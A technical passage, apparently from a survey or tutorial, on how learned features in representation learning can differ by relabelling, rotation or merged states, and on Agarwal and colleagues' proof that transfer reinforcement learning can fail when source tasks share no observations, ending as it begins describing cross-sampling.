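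Even Gaussian latents can be separated if they affect different parts of the observation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a representation that is correct up to rotation and searches for the rotation with the fewest links between latent and observed variables. For example, if one latent variable affects three pixels and another affects two others, there are five links. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate affects all five pixels, so there are ten. The theorem requires that no two latent variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables and that effects do not cancel by coincidence. Under these conditions, only the order and signs of the latent variables remain undetermined.

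Unlike a change of order, a change of scale can affect a linear learner that penalises large weights. For example, with one-hot features, a penalty of 1 and 100 visits to a state, the learner estimates the state's average next-step value as 100/101 of the observed mean. If the state's feature is 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty acts like 100 extra visits with value zero, and the estimate falls to half the mean. The difference becomes negligible with enough data or a weak enough penalty.

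### Merged states

Relabelling, rotation and rescaling are reversible, but merging two states is not. Suppose that in a source task, latent states z1 and z2 both lead to z3 whatever the agent does. Their images may look quite different, but the feature only has to predict the next observation, and that prediction is the same for both. A feature that gives z1 and z2 the same code therefore has the same likelihood as one that separates them, so training does not favour either.

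In another task, z1 might lead to a state worth 1 and z2 to a state worth 0. A linear learner finds both values if z1 and z2 have separate codes, however those codes are labelled. If they share a code, the learner has only one weight for both, and least squares sets it to 0.5 when the learner visits them equally often. The agent then cannot tell the good state from the bad one, however much target data it collects.

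States that behave almost identically cause a milder version of the problem. If z1 always leads to z3, while z2 leads to z3 in 99% of cases and to z4 in the rest, merging z1 and z2 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.0035 per transition. Grouping the red images wrongly lowered it by about 0.69 per transition, so the learner needs about 200 times as much data to get equally strong evidence that z1 and z2 differ.

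Additional source tasks help only if z1 and z2 behave differently in at least one of them. If the two states behave alike in every source, they also behave alike in a target that meets the weighted-sum requirement, because the weights do not depend on the current state. Merging them then does no harm. Merging can do harm when features are learned from too few sources, because the states may differ in a source that was left out. Agarwal and colleagues give merging as the reason why features from any single source failed in one of their combination-lock experiments.

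Methods that learn from altered copies of an image can lose information in a similar way. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a proof that guarantees recovery only for the latent factors that the alterations leave unchanged. If training treats differently coloured copies of an image as equivalent, the representation may not keep colour.

### Missing data

A feature can also be right on every source input and wrong on new ones. In their transfer paper, Agarwal and colleagues give an example from supervised learning, where the task is to predict the distribution of y from a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The inputs of the two source tasks are uniform on discs of radius 1/2 centred at (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). The target's inputs are uniform on a disc of the same size centred at (0, 1). The learner must choose between two features:

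- φ₁(x) is (1, 0) if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ x₁, and otherwise (0, 1).
- φ₂(x) is (0, 1) if x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and otherwise (1, 0).

Both features split the lower left of the plane along the diagonal. At the origin, the boundary of φ₁ turns upward along the vertical axis, and the boundary of φ₂ turns right along the horizontal axis.

| Inputs | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Source discs, above the diagonal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
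| Source discs, below the diagonal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Target disc, left half | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Target disc, right half | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two features differ on the diagonal, but a random input lands there with probability zero. In every task, y is drawn from a distribution p₁ when the true code is (1, 0) and from p₂ when it is (0, 1). These distributions do not overlap, and the learner is given both.

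The example meets the conditions for transfer described so far. All tasks share a feature, the target's μ equals the sources', and each code applies to half of each source's inputs. Source data still cannot distinguish φ₁ from φ₂, so any algorithm picks the wrong feature with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two possible worlds. Its prediction is then completely wrong on half of the target disc, which gives an average error of 1/2 in total variation (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1). The printed theorem states that no algorithm can reliably achieve an error of "at most" 1/2. This should be "below" 1/2, since the wrong feature gives an error of exactly 1/2. The proof also swaps p₁ and p₂ at one point, which does not affect the result.

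Relabelling does not cause this failure. The learner has each distribution matched to its code, so swapping the codes would ruin its fit to the source data.

Fitting new predictions to target data repairs only one of the two wrong choices. If φ₂ is true and the learner chose φ₁, the target disc has two codes but needs only one, and the learner can fit p₁ to both. If φ₁ is true and the learner chose φ₂, the whole disc has one code, so the missing data have produced merged states. Any single prediction then has an average error of at least 1/2, because p₁ and p₂ are at distance 1 from each other.

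The learner needs more than extra data from the source discs. It needs either inputs from the region where the target lies or a class of features that excludes one of the candidates. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Lu and colleagues that takes the second approach by assuming that two features fit equally well only if an invertible linear map relates them. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning offers a way to avoid the problem, because an observation in that setting is the outcome of an earlier transition.

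### Agreement with the truth and between runs

Reizinger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of identifiability. Absolute identifiability relates a learned feature to the true one, as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues. Relative identifiability relates two learned features to each other, whether or not either matches the true one, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, but call the absolute kind "structural" and the relative kind "statistical".

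For relabellings, absolute identifiability implies relative identifiability. If one run learns Π₁φ and another learns Π₂φ, then applying Π₂Π₁ᵀ to the first run's feature gives the second's. The reverse does not hold. If every run merges z1 with z2 because the source task treats them alike, the learned features match up to the order of their codes. None of them distinguishes z1 from z2, so a match between runs is not evidence that a feature is complete.

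The relative theorems also assume that the runs have the same distribution of inputs, so they do not apply when one run is on red images and the other is on blue ones.

| Departure from the true feature | What is lost | Does a refitted linear learner notice? | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | The meaning of single coordinates | Not a rotation; other maps only through the penalty on large weights | One-hot codes, or for continuous latents a property that rotation disturbs, such as non-Gaussian independence |
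| Permutation with rescaling | The order, signs and units of the coordinates | Not the order or signs; the scale only through the penalty | A common scale, and shared information that fixes the order |
| Merged states | The difference between two states | Yes, if the states have different values in the target, but refitting cannot separate them | A source task in which the states behave differently |
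| Missing data | Any guarantee for inputs outside the source data | It can correct a needless split but not a merger | Source data that cover the target's inputs, or a narrower class of features |

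## Which uses of a feature depend on its labelling

Two runs that number their states at random will seldom use the same numbering. Whether real training runs number their states at random depends on how they start and how they learn. A mismatch in numbering matters for some uses of the features but not others.

### Why separate runs get different labels

Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, prove that under common training conditions every labelling is equally likely. Their proof concerns a network's hidden units, the internal values whose order does not affect the output. The coordinates of φ are hidden units in this sense, because the model outputs only the product φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s'). The proof has two premises:

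- The random initialisation treats all units alike, so any starting point is as likely as a relabelled copy of it.
- Training preserves a relabelling. If a run starts from relabelled weights, it ends at the relabelled version of the network it would otherwise have reached.

Every starting point that leads to a given final network then has an equally likely relabelled version that leads to the relabelled network, so the two final networks are equally likely.

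The usual layer-by-layer initialisations meet the first premise. Gradient descent meets the second if the loss ignores the order of the units. In Piven and colleagues' toy example, the loss is w₁² + w₂². Its gradient is (2, 4) at the point (1, 2) and (4, 2) at the swapped point (2, 1), so a step from the swapped point gives the swapped result. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. This requires that the loss on every batch ignores the order, the optimiser's running averages start at zero, interchangeable units share the same settings, and the stopping rule does not refer to an index. A fixed dropout mask, which switches off the same units throughout training, breaks the symmetry because a unit that is off is not interchangeable with one that is on.

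Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained networks with two hidden neurons on data that a straight line can separate, then plotted the output weights of 10,000 saved networks. The main peak appears twice, once for each order of the neurons.

### The chance that runs agree

Suppose K independent runs all find the right n states, and each run's labelling is uniformly random. The first run can have any labelling, and each of the others matches it with probability 1/n!. So

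P(all K runs agree) = (1/n!)^(K−1).

Two runs label their states the same way by chance with probability 1/2 for two states, 1/6 for three, and less than one in three million for ten. With three states, five runs all agree with probability 1/1,296.

Two runs are more likely to agree on some of the states than on all of them, but on average they agree on only one. With n states, each state has probability 1/n of getting the same index in both runs, so the expected number of matches is n × 1/n = 1, however many states there are. With three states, one of the six relabellings matches all three, three match exactly one, and two match none, an average of one. With ten states, two runs will on average number nine of them differently.

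### What could make runs agree

These probabilities no longer apply if the runs share a starting point. Piven and colleagues describe earlier projects that took all their networks from one training trajectory, or fine-tuned them all from one pre-trained model, so the units tended to keep the same order across networks. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a learned dictionary. It starts with a language model's dictionary and trains it further on the version of the model that also handles images, so a researcher can follow a feature from one dictionary to the other. A shared start is less likely to keep features aligned when two tasks have no observations in common. An untrained network may respond to the red and blue images of the same state in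 unrelated ways, and then nothing steers those responses towards the same index.

A fixed ordering rule can also make separately learned labels agree. Laurent and colleagues define a standard form for a network by scaling each neuron's weights to length 1 and sorting the neurons. For latent states, the rule might number the state with the darkest images 1. This would work only if the states had the same order of brightness in every task.

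Learning features jointly from two sources gives both the same numbering from the start. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares language models of different designs by learning one dictionary for both. For a decoder shared between tasks, the data also need to overlap. An observation that occurs in two tasks has only one code under the shared decoder, so both tasks label that state the same way.

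### Refitting a linear learner

When a learner uses only one run's feature and fits its own weights, the labelling has no effect. The existence of suitable weights is clear from the identity (Πw)ᵀ(Πφ) = wᵀφ, but the learner must also find them. Take ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. Given features φᵢ and target values yᵢ, it computes

Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI and w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ.

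The matrix Λ is the covariance matrix of the features, without centring or averaging, plus the penalty. If Πφᵢ replaces every φᵢ, the new matrix is

Λ' = Σ ΠφᵢφᵢᵀΠᵀ + λI = ΠΛΠᵀ,

because ΠΠᵀ is the identity. The new weights are

w' = ΠΛ⁻¹Πᵀ Σ Πφᵢyᵢ = Πw.

A regression fitted to the relabelled feature has the same weights in permuted order, so every prediction stays the same. Permutations and rotations preserve the scalar products and distances between examples, which is the geometric reason given in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

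Exploration works in the same way. The agent in the transfer theory of Agarwal and colleagues runs optimistic least-squares value iteration (LSVI-UCB), an algorithm that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In the version for transfer, λ is 1 and the score of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + wᵀφ(s,a) + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)).

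The last term is the bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, and β sets its size. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. For one-hot features it is the number of visits plus 1. After a relabelling, the expression under the root becomes

(Πφ)ᵀ(ΠΛ⁻¹Πᵀ)(Πφ) = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ,

so the bonus is also unchanged.

The whole algorithm therefore behaves identically under both labellings. In the first episode there are no data, so Λ = I and w = 0 under any labelling. In later episodes the agent works backwards from the end, where the remaining value is zero. If the values at step h+1 are the same under both labellings, the regression targets at step h are too, and so are the scores and values there. The agent then takes the same actions and, given the same random draws from the environment, collects the same data for the next episode. This requires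 only that the agent not use latent indices to break ties between actions. Each step can have its own permutation, because the algorithm passes only the values of observations from one step to another.

This example has three latent states at one step and a single action. Run A numbers the states 1, 2, 3, and run B numbers them 2, 3, 1. The penalty is 1, and the bonus column leaves out the factor β.

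| State | Visits | Sum of next-step values | Run A's code | Run B's code | Predicted value | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 99 | 90 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 90/100 = 0.9 | 1/√100 = 0.1 |
| z2 | 24 | 7.5 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 7.5/25 = 0.3 | 1/√25 = 0.2 |
| z3 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0/4 = 0 | 1/√4 = 0.5 |

With run A's feature, the diagonal of Λ is (100, 25, 4) and the weights are (0.9, 0.3, 0). With run B's feature, the diagonal is (4, 100, 25) and the weights are (0, 0.9, 0.3). For an image from z1, the learner looks up weight 1 in run A and weight 2 in run B, and both weights are 0.9.

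### Combinations that assume a common index

Relabelling does not harm a single feature, but it can break a combination of features that assumes a common index. One can test a combination of features from runs A and B by relabelling each with a different permutation and refitting whatever the procedure fits to it. The combination is safe if the result never changes. If the result stays the same only when both features get the same permutation, the combination is unsafe unless the labels have already been matched.

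Averaging predictions passes this test. Learners fitted on runs A and B both predict 0.9 for z1, and so does their average. Quantities that identify a state by a property also pass. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) makes this point about mixture models, where an analyst can estimate the weight of the component with the largest variance but cannot unambiguously estimate the weight of component 3. In the example, the largest of the three fitted weights is 0.9 in both runs, while weight 1 is 0.9 in run A and 0 in run B.

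**Reusing fitted weights.** Suppose an agent applies run A's weights (0.9, 0.3, 0) to run B's codes. The prediction becomes 0.3 for z1, 0 for z2 and 0.9 for z3, so the worst state now looks the best. If the agent also reuses run A's matrix Λ, z3 gets a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.5, as if the agent had visited it 99 times instead of three. The agent can fix both errors by discarding the old weights and matrix and refitting on run B's feature, which still distinguishes all three states.

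In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tried such a combination in a car-racing game. They split each trained agent into an encoder, which turns images into features, and a controller, which turns features into actions. They then joined encoders and controllers from runs that differed only in random seed. These agents scored 175 on average, with a standard deviation of 304. When they first mapped one run's features onto the other's, using matched pairs of observations, the average rose to 822. The map could rotate and shift the features as well as reorder them, so the experiment shows that the runs used different coordinates but not how much of the mismatch came from relabelling.

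If the three states are equally common, unit 1 of run A and unit 1 of run B have a correlation of −0.5, because they never respond to the same image. The same is true of unit 2 and of unit 3. Someone who compared the runs by unit index would conclude that they had learned different things, although both sort the images into the same three groups. The runs agree on which pairs of images share a code, and this comparison does not depend on how the units are labelled.

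*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that most measures of similarity between representations do not depend on the order of the neurons, because that order is arbitrary. To compare individual units, researchers first match them. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) aligns up to 1,024 hidden units across random seeds before comparing their weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) computes a one-to-one matching for each of the 36 pairs among nine dictionaries.

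A classifier's outputs are an exception, since the training labels fix which output means "cat" in every run. Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring the order of these outputs would be a mistake, because two models that were each certain of a different class would count as equivalent.

**Averaging features.** The average of run A's and run B's codes is (½, ½, 0) for z1, (0, ½, ½) for z2 and (½, 0, ½) for z3. A linear learner can still separate these codes. If run B had instead swapped only the indices of z2 and z3, both states would have the average code (0, ½, ½), and the learner could not separate them. Averaging the original two runs with a third that numbers the states 3, 1, 2 gives every state the code (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

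The average over all six relabellings is also (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for every state, because each state gets each index in two of the six. With n states, (n−1)! of the n! relabellings give a particular state a particular index, so every entry of the average is 1/n. The averaged code therefore contains no information about the state, and a linear learner that receives it must predict the same value for every state.

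Label switching spoils Bayesian averages in the same way. Laurent and colleagues derive a corresponding result for the weights within a layer of a neural network. Averaging the weights of whole networks raises the same problem, and differences between the networks themselves cause others.

Piven and colleagues measured how much ignoring the labels hurts performance on a related task, generating the weights of new networks from a collection of trained ones. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the generated networks with real ones in accuracy and in similarity to the collection. On networks that classify handwritten digits, an existing generator called DeepWeightFlow scored 0.27 when it learned from unaligned networks and 0.55 when it learned from aligned ones. Their own generator scored 0.91 without alignment. Relabelling its input only relabels its output, by design, and they prove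 that aligning the training networks would leave its expected training loss unchanged. A method can therefore combine many runs safely without a common index if its design does not assume one.

**Joining decoders.** Suppose that run A was trained only on red images and run B only on blue ones, with the same numberings as before. A single decoder then uses run A's index for red images and run B's for blue ones. R1 and B1 denote the red and blue images of z1, and so on. In the target task, each state appears equally often in each colour, and the true next-step values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.

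| Joint code | Red images | Blue images | Value learned with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1, true value 0.9 | B3, true value 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | R2, true value 0.3 | B1, true value 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | R3, true value 0 | B2, true value 0.3 | 0.15 |

Each run distinguished all three states, but every joint code now covers images of two different states. Refitting the weights fixed the earlier mistake with run A's weights, but it cannot separate merged states, so the learner learns the average of their values. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an agent may learn different permutations in different source tasks, which then "collapse in the target task", and they base a formal theorem on this danger.

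The collapse happens because both runs' indices share the same three slots. A decoder with six codes, three for red images and three for blue, would not merge any states, whatever the two labellings were. But the learner would then have to estimate each state's value twice, once per colour, and what it learned from red images of a state would not carry over to blue ones.

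## A proof that transfer can fail when tasks share no observations

Agarwal and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem based on mismatched labels. It applies to learners with online access to the source tasks, which can play each task from its start but cannot reset it to an observation of their choice. For any method such a learner uses to pre-train a one-hot feature, there are tasks on which, however long it pre-trains, it has at least an even chance of learning a feature that halves the achievable reward.

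### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns K source tasks and one target task that meet these conditions:

- Every task is a Block MDP, and all of them share one true decoder.
- The latent transition probabilities T(z'|z,a) are the same in every task, including the target.
- In each source task and at each step, some policy reaches every pair of latent state and action with at least a fixed positive probability.
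- For every next observation s', the target's μ(s') is a weighted sum of the sources' μ_k(s').

The reachability condition has a more general form for low-rank MDPs. Agarwal and colleagues average the matrix φφᵀ over a policy's visits and require the smallest eigenvalue of the average to be at least some ψ > 0. For one-hot features, the averaged matrix is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the pairs (z,a), so its smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the least likely pair.

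The conclusion holds for any pre-training algorithm. Some choice of tasks makes the algorithm output, with probability at least 1/2, a feature φ̂ so poor that V* − V^π ≥ 1/2 for every policy of the form

π(s) = f( φ̂(s,a) for all a, r(s,a) for all a ).

Here V* is the value of the best policy in the target, and f can be any function. An episode's total reward is at most 1.

These conditions rule out some simpler explanations of failure. The agent can visit every latent state in every source, and the target follows the same latent rules as the sources. Every target image also appears in a source, unlike the target disc in the supervised example, which lay outside the source data.

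### A feature that cannot predict the target

Agarwal and colleagues first prove a version about prediction, using the world with red images in task 1, blue images in task 2 and two latent states that never change. The learner has to choose between two decoders:

| Images | ψ₁ | ψ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 |
| R2 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 |
| B2 | 2 | 1 |

For each source, the learner also chooses μ_k from two candidates, which list the task's two emission distributions in opposite orders. Suppose ψ₁ is the true decoder. After an image from B1, the next image comes from z1's blue images. The learner can predict this with ψ₁ by listing z1's emissions first, or with ψ₂, which gives B1 the code 2, by listing them second. The decoders agree on red images, so they give every transition in the source data the same probability.

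Using a criterion other than likelihood would not help. Suppose ψ₁ is true and B1 shows z1 in one world, while ψ₂ is true and B1 shows z2 in another. If every episode starts in either state with equal probability, the data from task 2 have the same distribution in both worlds, with each episode equally likely to show only B1 or only B2. Let p be the probability that the algorithm picks ψ₂ after seeing such data. It is wrong with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in one of them. This holds for any number of episodes, even if the class contains only two decoders.

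In the target, suppose ψ₁ is true and the learner has picked ψ₂. Code 1 now covers R1 and B2, and code 2 covers R2 and B1. Let q be the learner's prediction of the next observation after code 1. The correct prediction is z1's emission distribution after R1 and z2's after B2. These distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, and by the triangle inequality the distances from q to the two of them add up to at least 1. The same holds for code 2. When each group of images makes up a quarter of the data, the average error is therefore at least

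(1 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

This bound applies to every μ that the learner could put on top of the frozen feature, including one fitted to unlimited target data.

The same algebra works for more states. Let the learned feature be φ on red images and Πφ on blue ones, for some relabelling Π. This feature fits Task 2 perfectly with Πμ₂ in place of μ₂. In the target, a single vector μ'(s') must serve both colours. If every one-hot code occurs in both colours, fitting the red images requires μ' = μ and fitting the blue ones requires μ' = Πμ. Both hold only if Πμ = μ, which means that the states whose labels Π exchanges lead to the same next observations with the same probabilities. Otherwise, no choice of μ' fits the target for both colours.

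The bad predictions do not reduce the agent's reward in this example. It cannot influence the latent state, so it does best by taking the action with the highest immediate reward, which it already knows.

### A feature that cannot guide actions

To turn the error into lost reward, Agarwal and colleagues make the actions matter. An episode now has two steps. It starts in z1 or z2 with equal probability, and the agent's first action determines where it goes:

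| Latent state | After a1 | After a2 |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | z3 | z4 |
| z2 | z4 | z3 |

The first step gives no reward. At the second step, the reward is 1 in z3 and 0 in z4, whichever action the agent takes. The best policy takes a1 in z1 and a2 in z2, so it always reaches z3 and has value V* = 1. The reachability condition also holds, because an agent that picks its first action at random reaches each of the four first-step state-action pairs with probability 1/4.

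The first-step images are the same as before, and so is the choice between ψ₁ and ψ₂. If ψ₁ is true and the learner picks ψ₂, its agent faces this situation in the target:

| Images | Share of episodes | Learned code | Action that leads to z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1/4 | 1 | a1 |
| B2 | 1/4 | 1 | a2 |
| R2 | 1/4 | 2 | a2 |
| B1 | 1/4 | 2 | a1 |

The policy sees only the code and the first-step rewards, which are all zero, so it must treat R1 and B2 alike. Suppose it takes a1 with probability p on code 1 and probability q on code 2. Its value is

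V^π = ¼[p + (1 − p) + (1 − q) + q] = ½.

Every policy on this feature earns exactly 1/2, the same as tossing a coin, and V* − V^π = 1/2.

More practice in the target does not help. The optimistic least-squares algorithm from the transfer theory estimates an average next-step value for each code and action. All four true averages are 1/2, because within each code, each action is right for one group of images and wrong for the other. As visits accumulate, the estimates approach 1/2 and the exploration bonuses shrink, so the agent never learns to prefer either action.

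### Whether shared dynamics give the labels away

A learner might know that the latent rules are the same in every task. It could then look for red and blue images that respond to actions in the same way. A theorem about any pre-training algorithm must cover such a learner.

In the two-step example, the transition table can't distinguish z1 from z2 or z3 from z4, because it stays the same if we swap both pairs. For example, "a1 takes z1 to z3" becomes "a1 takes z2 to z4", which is also in the table. Swapping only z1 and z2 would produce "a1 takes z2 to z3", which is false. The proof therefore requires z3 and z4 to be as hard to match across the sources as z1 and z2.

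The printed proof leaves this point open. It specifies images for the first step but not the second, and it writes μ as a function of z3 and z4 themselves. If the agent could recognise z3 in both sources, it would notice that a1 leads to z3 from R1 and B1 but not from B2, and it could pair R1 with B1.

Giving the second-step states their own images closes the gap. Let z3 and z4 produce R3 and R4 in task 1. In task 2, suppose the agent finds that a1 leads from B1 to B3 and from B2 to B4, while a2 leads from B1 to B4 and from B2 to B3. These transitions fit a world where B1 shows z1 and B3 shows z3 as well as they fit one where B1 shows z2 and B3 shows z4. The target task again mixes the colours. The agent must also see no rewards in the source tasks, since a reward of 1 would identify z3. The theorem is consistent with this condition because it describes the source tasks only by their transitions.

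The weighted-sum requirement applies to next observations, so it does not cover the first image of an episode. Adding an extra step at the start of each episode would bring the original first image under the requirement without revealing any labels. The extra step would show one fixed image, and every action from it would lead to z1 or z2 with equal probability.

#### Learners that fit each source separately

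A learner can also fail when z3 and z4 are recognisable, if its method ignores the fact that the dynamics are shared. The joint maximum likelihood of Agarwal and colleagues fits a separate μ_k for every source. With the coordinates in the order (1,a1), (1,a2), (2,a1), (2,a2), and with z3 and z4 directly visible, the true vectors are

μ(z3) = (1, 0, 0, 1) and μ(z4) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

The printed proof gives these vectors only two entries, although the feature has four. Exchanging the indices of z1 and z2 turns each vector into the other. A learner that has picked ψ₂ can therefore achieve as high a likelihood as with ψ₁ by using the true vectors in task 1 and the exchanged ones in task 2. If it had to use the same vectors in both tasks, only ψ₁ would fit.

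When two sources share no observations and each has its own flexible μ_k, this training objective gives the same likelihood for every relabelling of one source relative to the other. This holds whatever the latent dynamics are, so it does not depend on any symmetry. Only the theorem's claim about every possible algorithm requires special dynamics.

The later paper *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (Bose, Du and Fazel, 2024) uses the same objective, a joint likelihood with a separate μ_k for each source. It keeps the shared feature and the weighted-sum requirement, but its learner receives episodes recorded in advance. A collection of red episodes and a collection of blue ones would leave this likelihood tied as well, because an agent playing the source tasks could have collected the same episodes. Bose and colleagues also measure how uncertain the learned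 model is at each observation and action, which helps when data are scarce but does not match labels.

#### How special the symmetry is

The theorem's claim about every algorithm holds only if the relabelling preserves the effect of each named action. A corridor that forms a perfect ring allows such a relabelling. Moving clockwise by one place works the same way everywhere, so renaming every position to the next one leaves the effect of each action unchanged. A floor plan with a dead end has no such rotation. Reflecting a floor plan does not generally qualify either, because it also exchanges "turn left" and "turn right".

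An extension to a ring, which is not in the paper, also shows that the theorem's numbers are not the worst possible. Each episode starts at one of ten positions on the ring, chosen with equal probability. The agent makes one move of 0 to 9 places clockwise and receives a reward of 1 if it lands on one particular position, so each starting position has exactly one correct action. If two sources share no images at either step and contain no rewards, the blue labels can be shifted relative to the red ones by any of ten amounts, and the source data fit all ten equally well.

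A learner that must pick one shift is wrong with probability at least 9/10 in at least one of the possible worlds. When it is wrong, each code covers red images of one position and blue images of another. The two groups of images need different actions, so no policy can earn more than 1/2.

Adding a source makes the problem worse because it brings another unknown labelling, although extra sources usually help transfer by revealing more about the dynamics. With red, blue and green sources, two relative shifts are unknown. If they are random, the three colours all have different shifts with probability 9/10 × 8/10 = 0.72. Every code then covers three positions with three different correct actions, and the best policy earns 1/3.

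#### Matching statistics across tasks

When the dynamics or the starting states are less symmetric, a learner can use them to pair observations from the two tasks. *Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) studies a source and a target task that differ only in what the agent observes. The algorithm plays the same random sequence of actions in both tasks and compares the mean and higher moments of the observed features at each step. It then adjusts a map from target features to source features until these statistics agree, without using rewards from the target. On continuous control tasks and Atari games, the transferred policy often came close to the best possible performance with about a tenth of the target samples needed to learn from scratch.

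In the two-step example, these statistics would carry no information about the labels. Each state accounts for half of the opening images in both sources. After either action, half of the second-step images come from z3 and half from z4. Both ways of pairing the colours therefore match every statistic. If both tasks instead started in z1 70% of the time, R1 and B1 would each make up 70% of the opening images in their own task, and those frequencies alone would be enough to pair them.

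So the theorem also relies on the equal starting probabilities. A learner that knew the tasks had the same unequal starting distribution could recover the labels without using any transitions. The likelihood of Agarwal and colleagues would not include this information, because it covers only the probability of what follows a given observation and action.

### What the agent sees and whether it can revise the feature

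The function f in the theorem is unrestricted, so replacing the linear learner with a deep network would not recover the lost reward. Memory would not help either, because the only decision that matters comes at the start of the episode. The loss is unavoidable because the policy receives only the feature and the rewards.

An agent that also saw the colour of the image could earn the full reward. Each of the four combinations of colour and code, such as a red image with code 1, belongs to a single latent state, so the agent would learn what each action does for each combination separately.

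The loss also depends on freezing the feature. In the earlier world where the latent state never changes, suppose that each state has two red and two blue images, which the target shows equally often. With the true decoder, the learner assigns probability 1/4 to each image that can come next. With the wrong decoder, its best prediction assigns probability 1/8 to each of the eight images. Every target transition therefore favours the true decoder as strongly as each red transition in task 1 favoured the right grouping, and a few dozen would be enough to tell the two decoders apart.

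The source data cannot separate ψ₁ from ψ₂, but a small amount of target data can, because it includes transitions between images of different colours, which neither source contains. The theorem would not apply to a learner that kept both candidates and chose between them using target data.

### Features that record the source

The theorem's phrase "any pre-training algorithm" is too broad if read literally, because an algorithm could return the image itself as its feature, and a policy using that feature could be optimal. The proof excludes this by letting the algorithm choose only between ψ₁ and ψ₂, each of which has one code per latent state. Using raw images would defeat the purpose of pre-training, because the agent would have to learn about each image separately. A compromise is to use more codes than there are states but fewer than there are images.

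Agarwal and colleagues do not analyse this compromise, so the argument and estimate below go beyond their paper. During pre-training, the learner can identify which source it is playing, so it can keep separate codes for red and blue images, as the six-code decoder for three states does. When the sources share no images, a classifier trained on source data can identify which source each target image belongs to.

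| Feature in the two-step example | First-step codes, ignoring actions | Best value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| True decoder | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong decoder | 2 | 1/2 |
| Codes tagged by source | 4 | 1 |
| Raw image | One per image | 1 |

To see that tagging works in general, let Π_k be the unknown relabelling in source k. The tagged feature φ̃(s,a) consists of K blocks of d numbers. For an observation from source k, block k contains Π_kφ(s,a) and all the other blocks are zero. Now build a vector μ̃(s') whose k-th block is Π_kμ(s'), where μ belongs to the target. Only block k contributes to the inner product, so

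φ̃(s,a)ᵀμ̃(s') = (Π_kφ(s,a))ᵀ(Π_kμ(s')) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s') = P(s'|s,a).

The target is therefore a low-rank MDP in the tagged feature, with dimension Kd instead of d, whatever the relabellings are. It also meets the size limits in the definition. The feature φ̃ has the same norm as φ, and stacking K blocks raises the limit on μ from √d to √(Kd), which is the limit in the definition for dimension Kd.

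This relies on the theorem's condition that all tasks have the same latent dynamics. If the dynamics differed, a source's codes might merge states that behave differently in the target, and a tag would not separate them.

The price of tagging is slower learning in the target. For a target that is a plain mixture of the sources, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues on regret over T episodes grows as

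H² d^1.5 √T,

leaving aside logarithms. Replacing d with Kd gives

H² (Kd)^1.5 √T = K^1.5 × H² d^1.5 √T.

The bound is therefore larger by a factor of K^1.5, or about 2.8 for two sources and 11 for five. Average regret per episode falls with the square root of T, so restoring the original guarantee takes K³ times as many episodes, or 8 times for two sources and 125 times for five.

These figures come from an upper bound and probably overstate the number of episodes needed. If K tagged codes split equally the visits that a single code would have received, estimating the average value for each code and action to the same precision takes about K times as many episodes. For a combination lock with five sources, the learner would estimate 150 averages at each step instead of 30. That is still far fewer than one for every noisy observation vector, so the agent would keep much of the benefit of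 pre-training even though it never learned which red code matched which blue one.

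## Tying labels together during training

A learner that tags its codes by source does not have to match codes across sources. If it can reset a simulator, it can instead match them during training, by starting one task from an observation taken from another and recording what happens next. Agarwal and colleagues call this procedure cross-sampling. They use it in their algorithm, RepTransfer, and base the main positive result of their transfer paper on it.

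The learner needs generative access to the source tasks, meaning it can choose any observation and action at any step and sample the next observation from that task's transition probabilities. In the target task, it has only online access.

### Cross-sampling step by step

RepTransfer pre-trains a feature on K sources as follows:

1. In each source i, the learner finds an exploratory policy π_i, one that reaches every latent state and action reasonably often. It first learns a transition model from play, ignoring rewards and seeking out poorly known observations. It then trains π_i inside that model, which takes no further data from the source.
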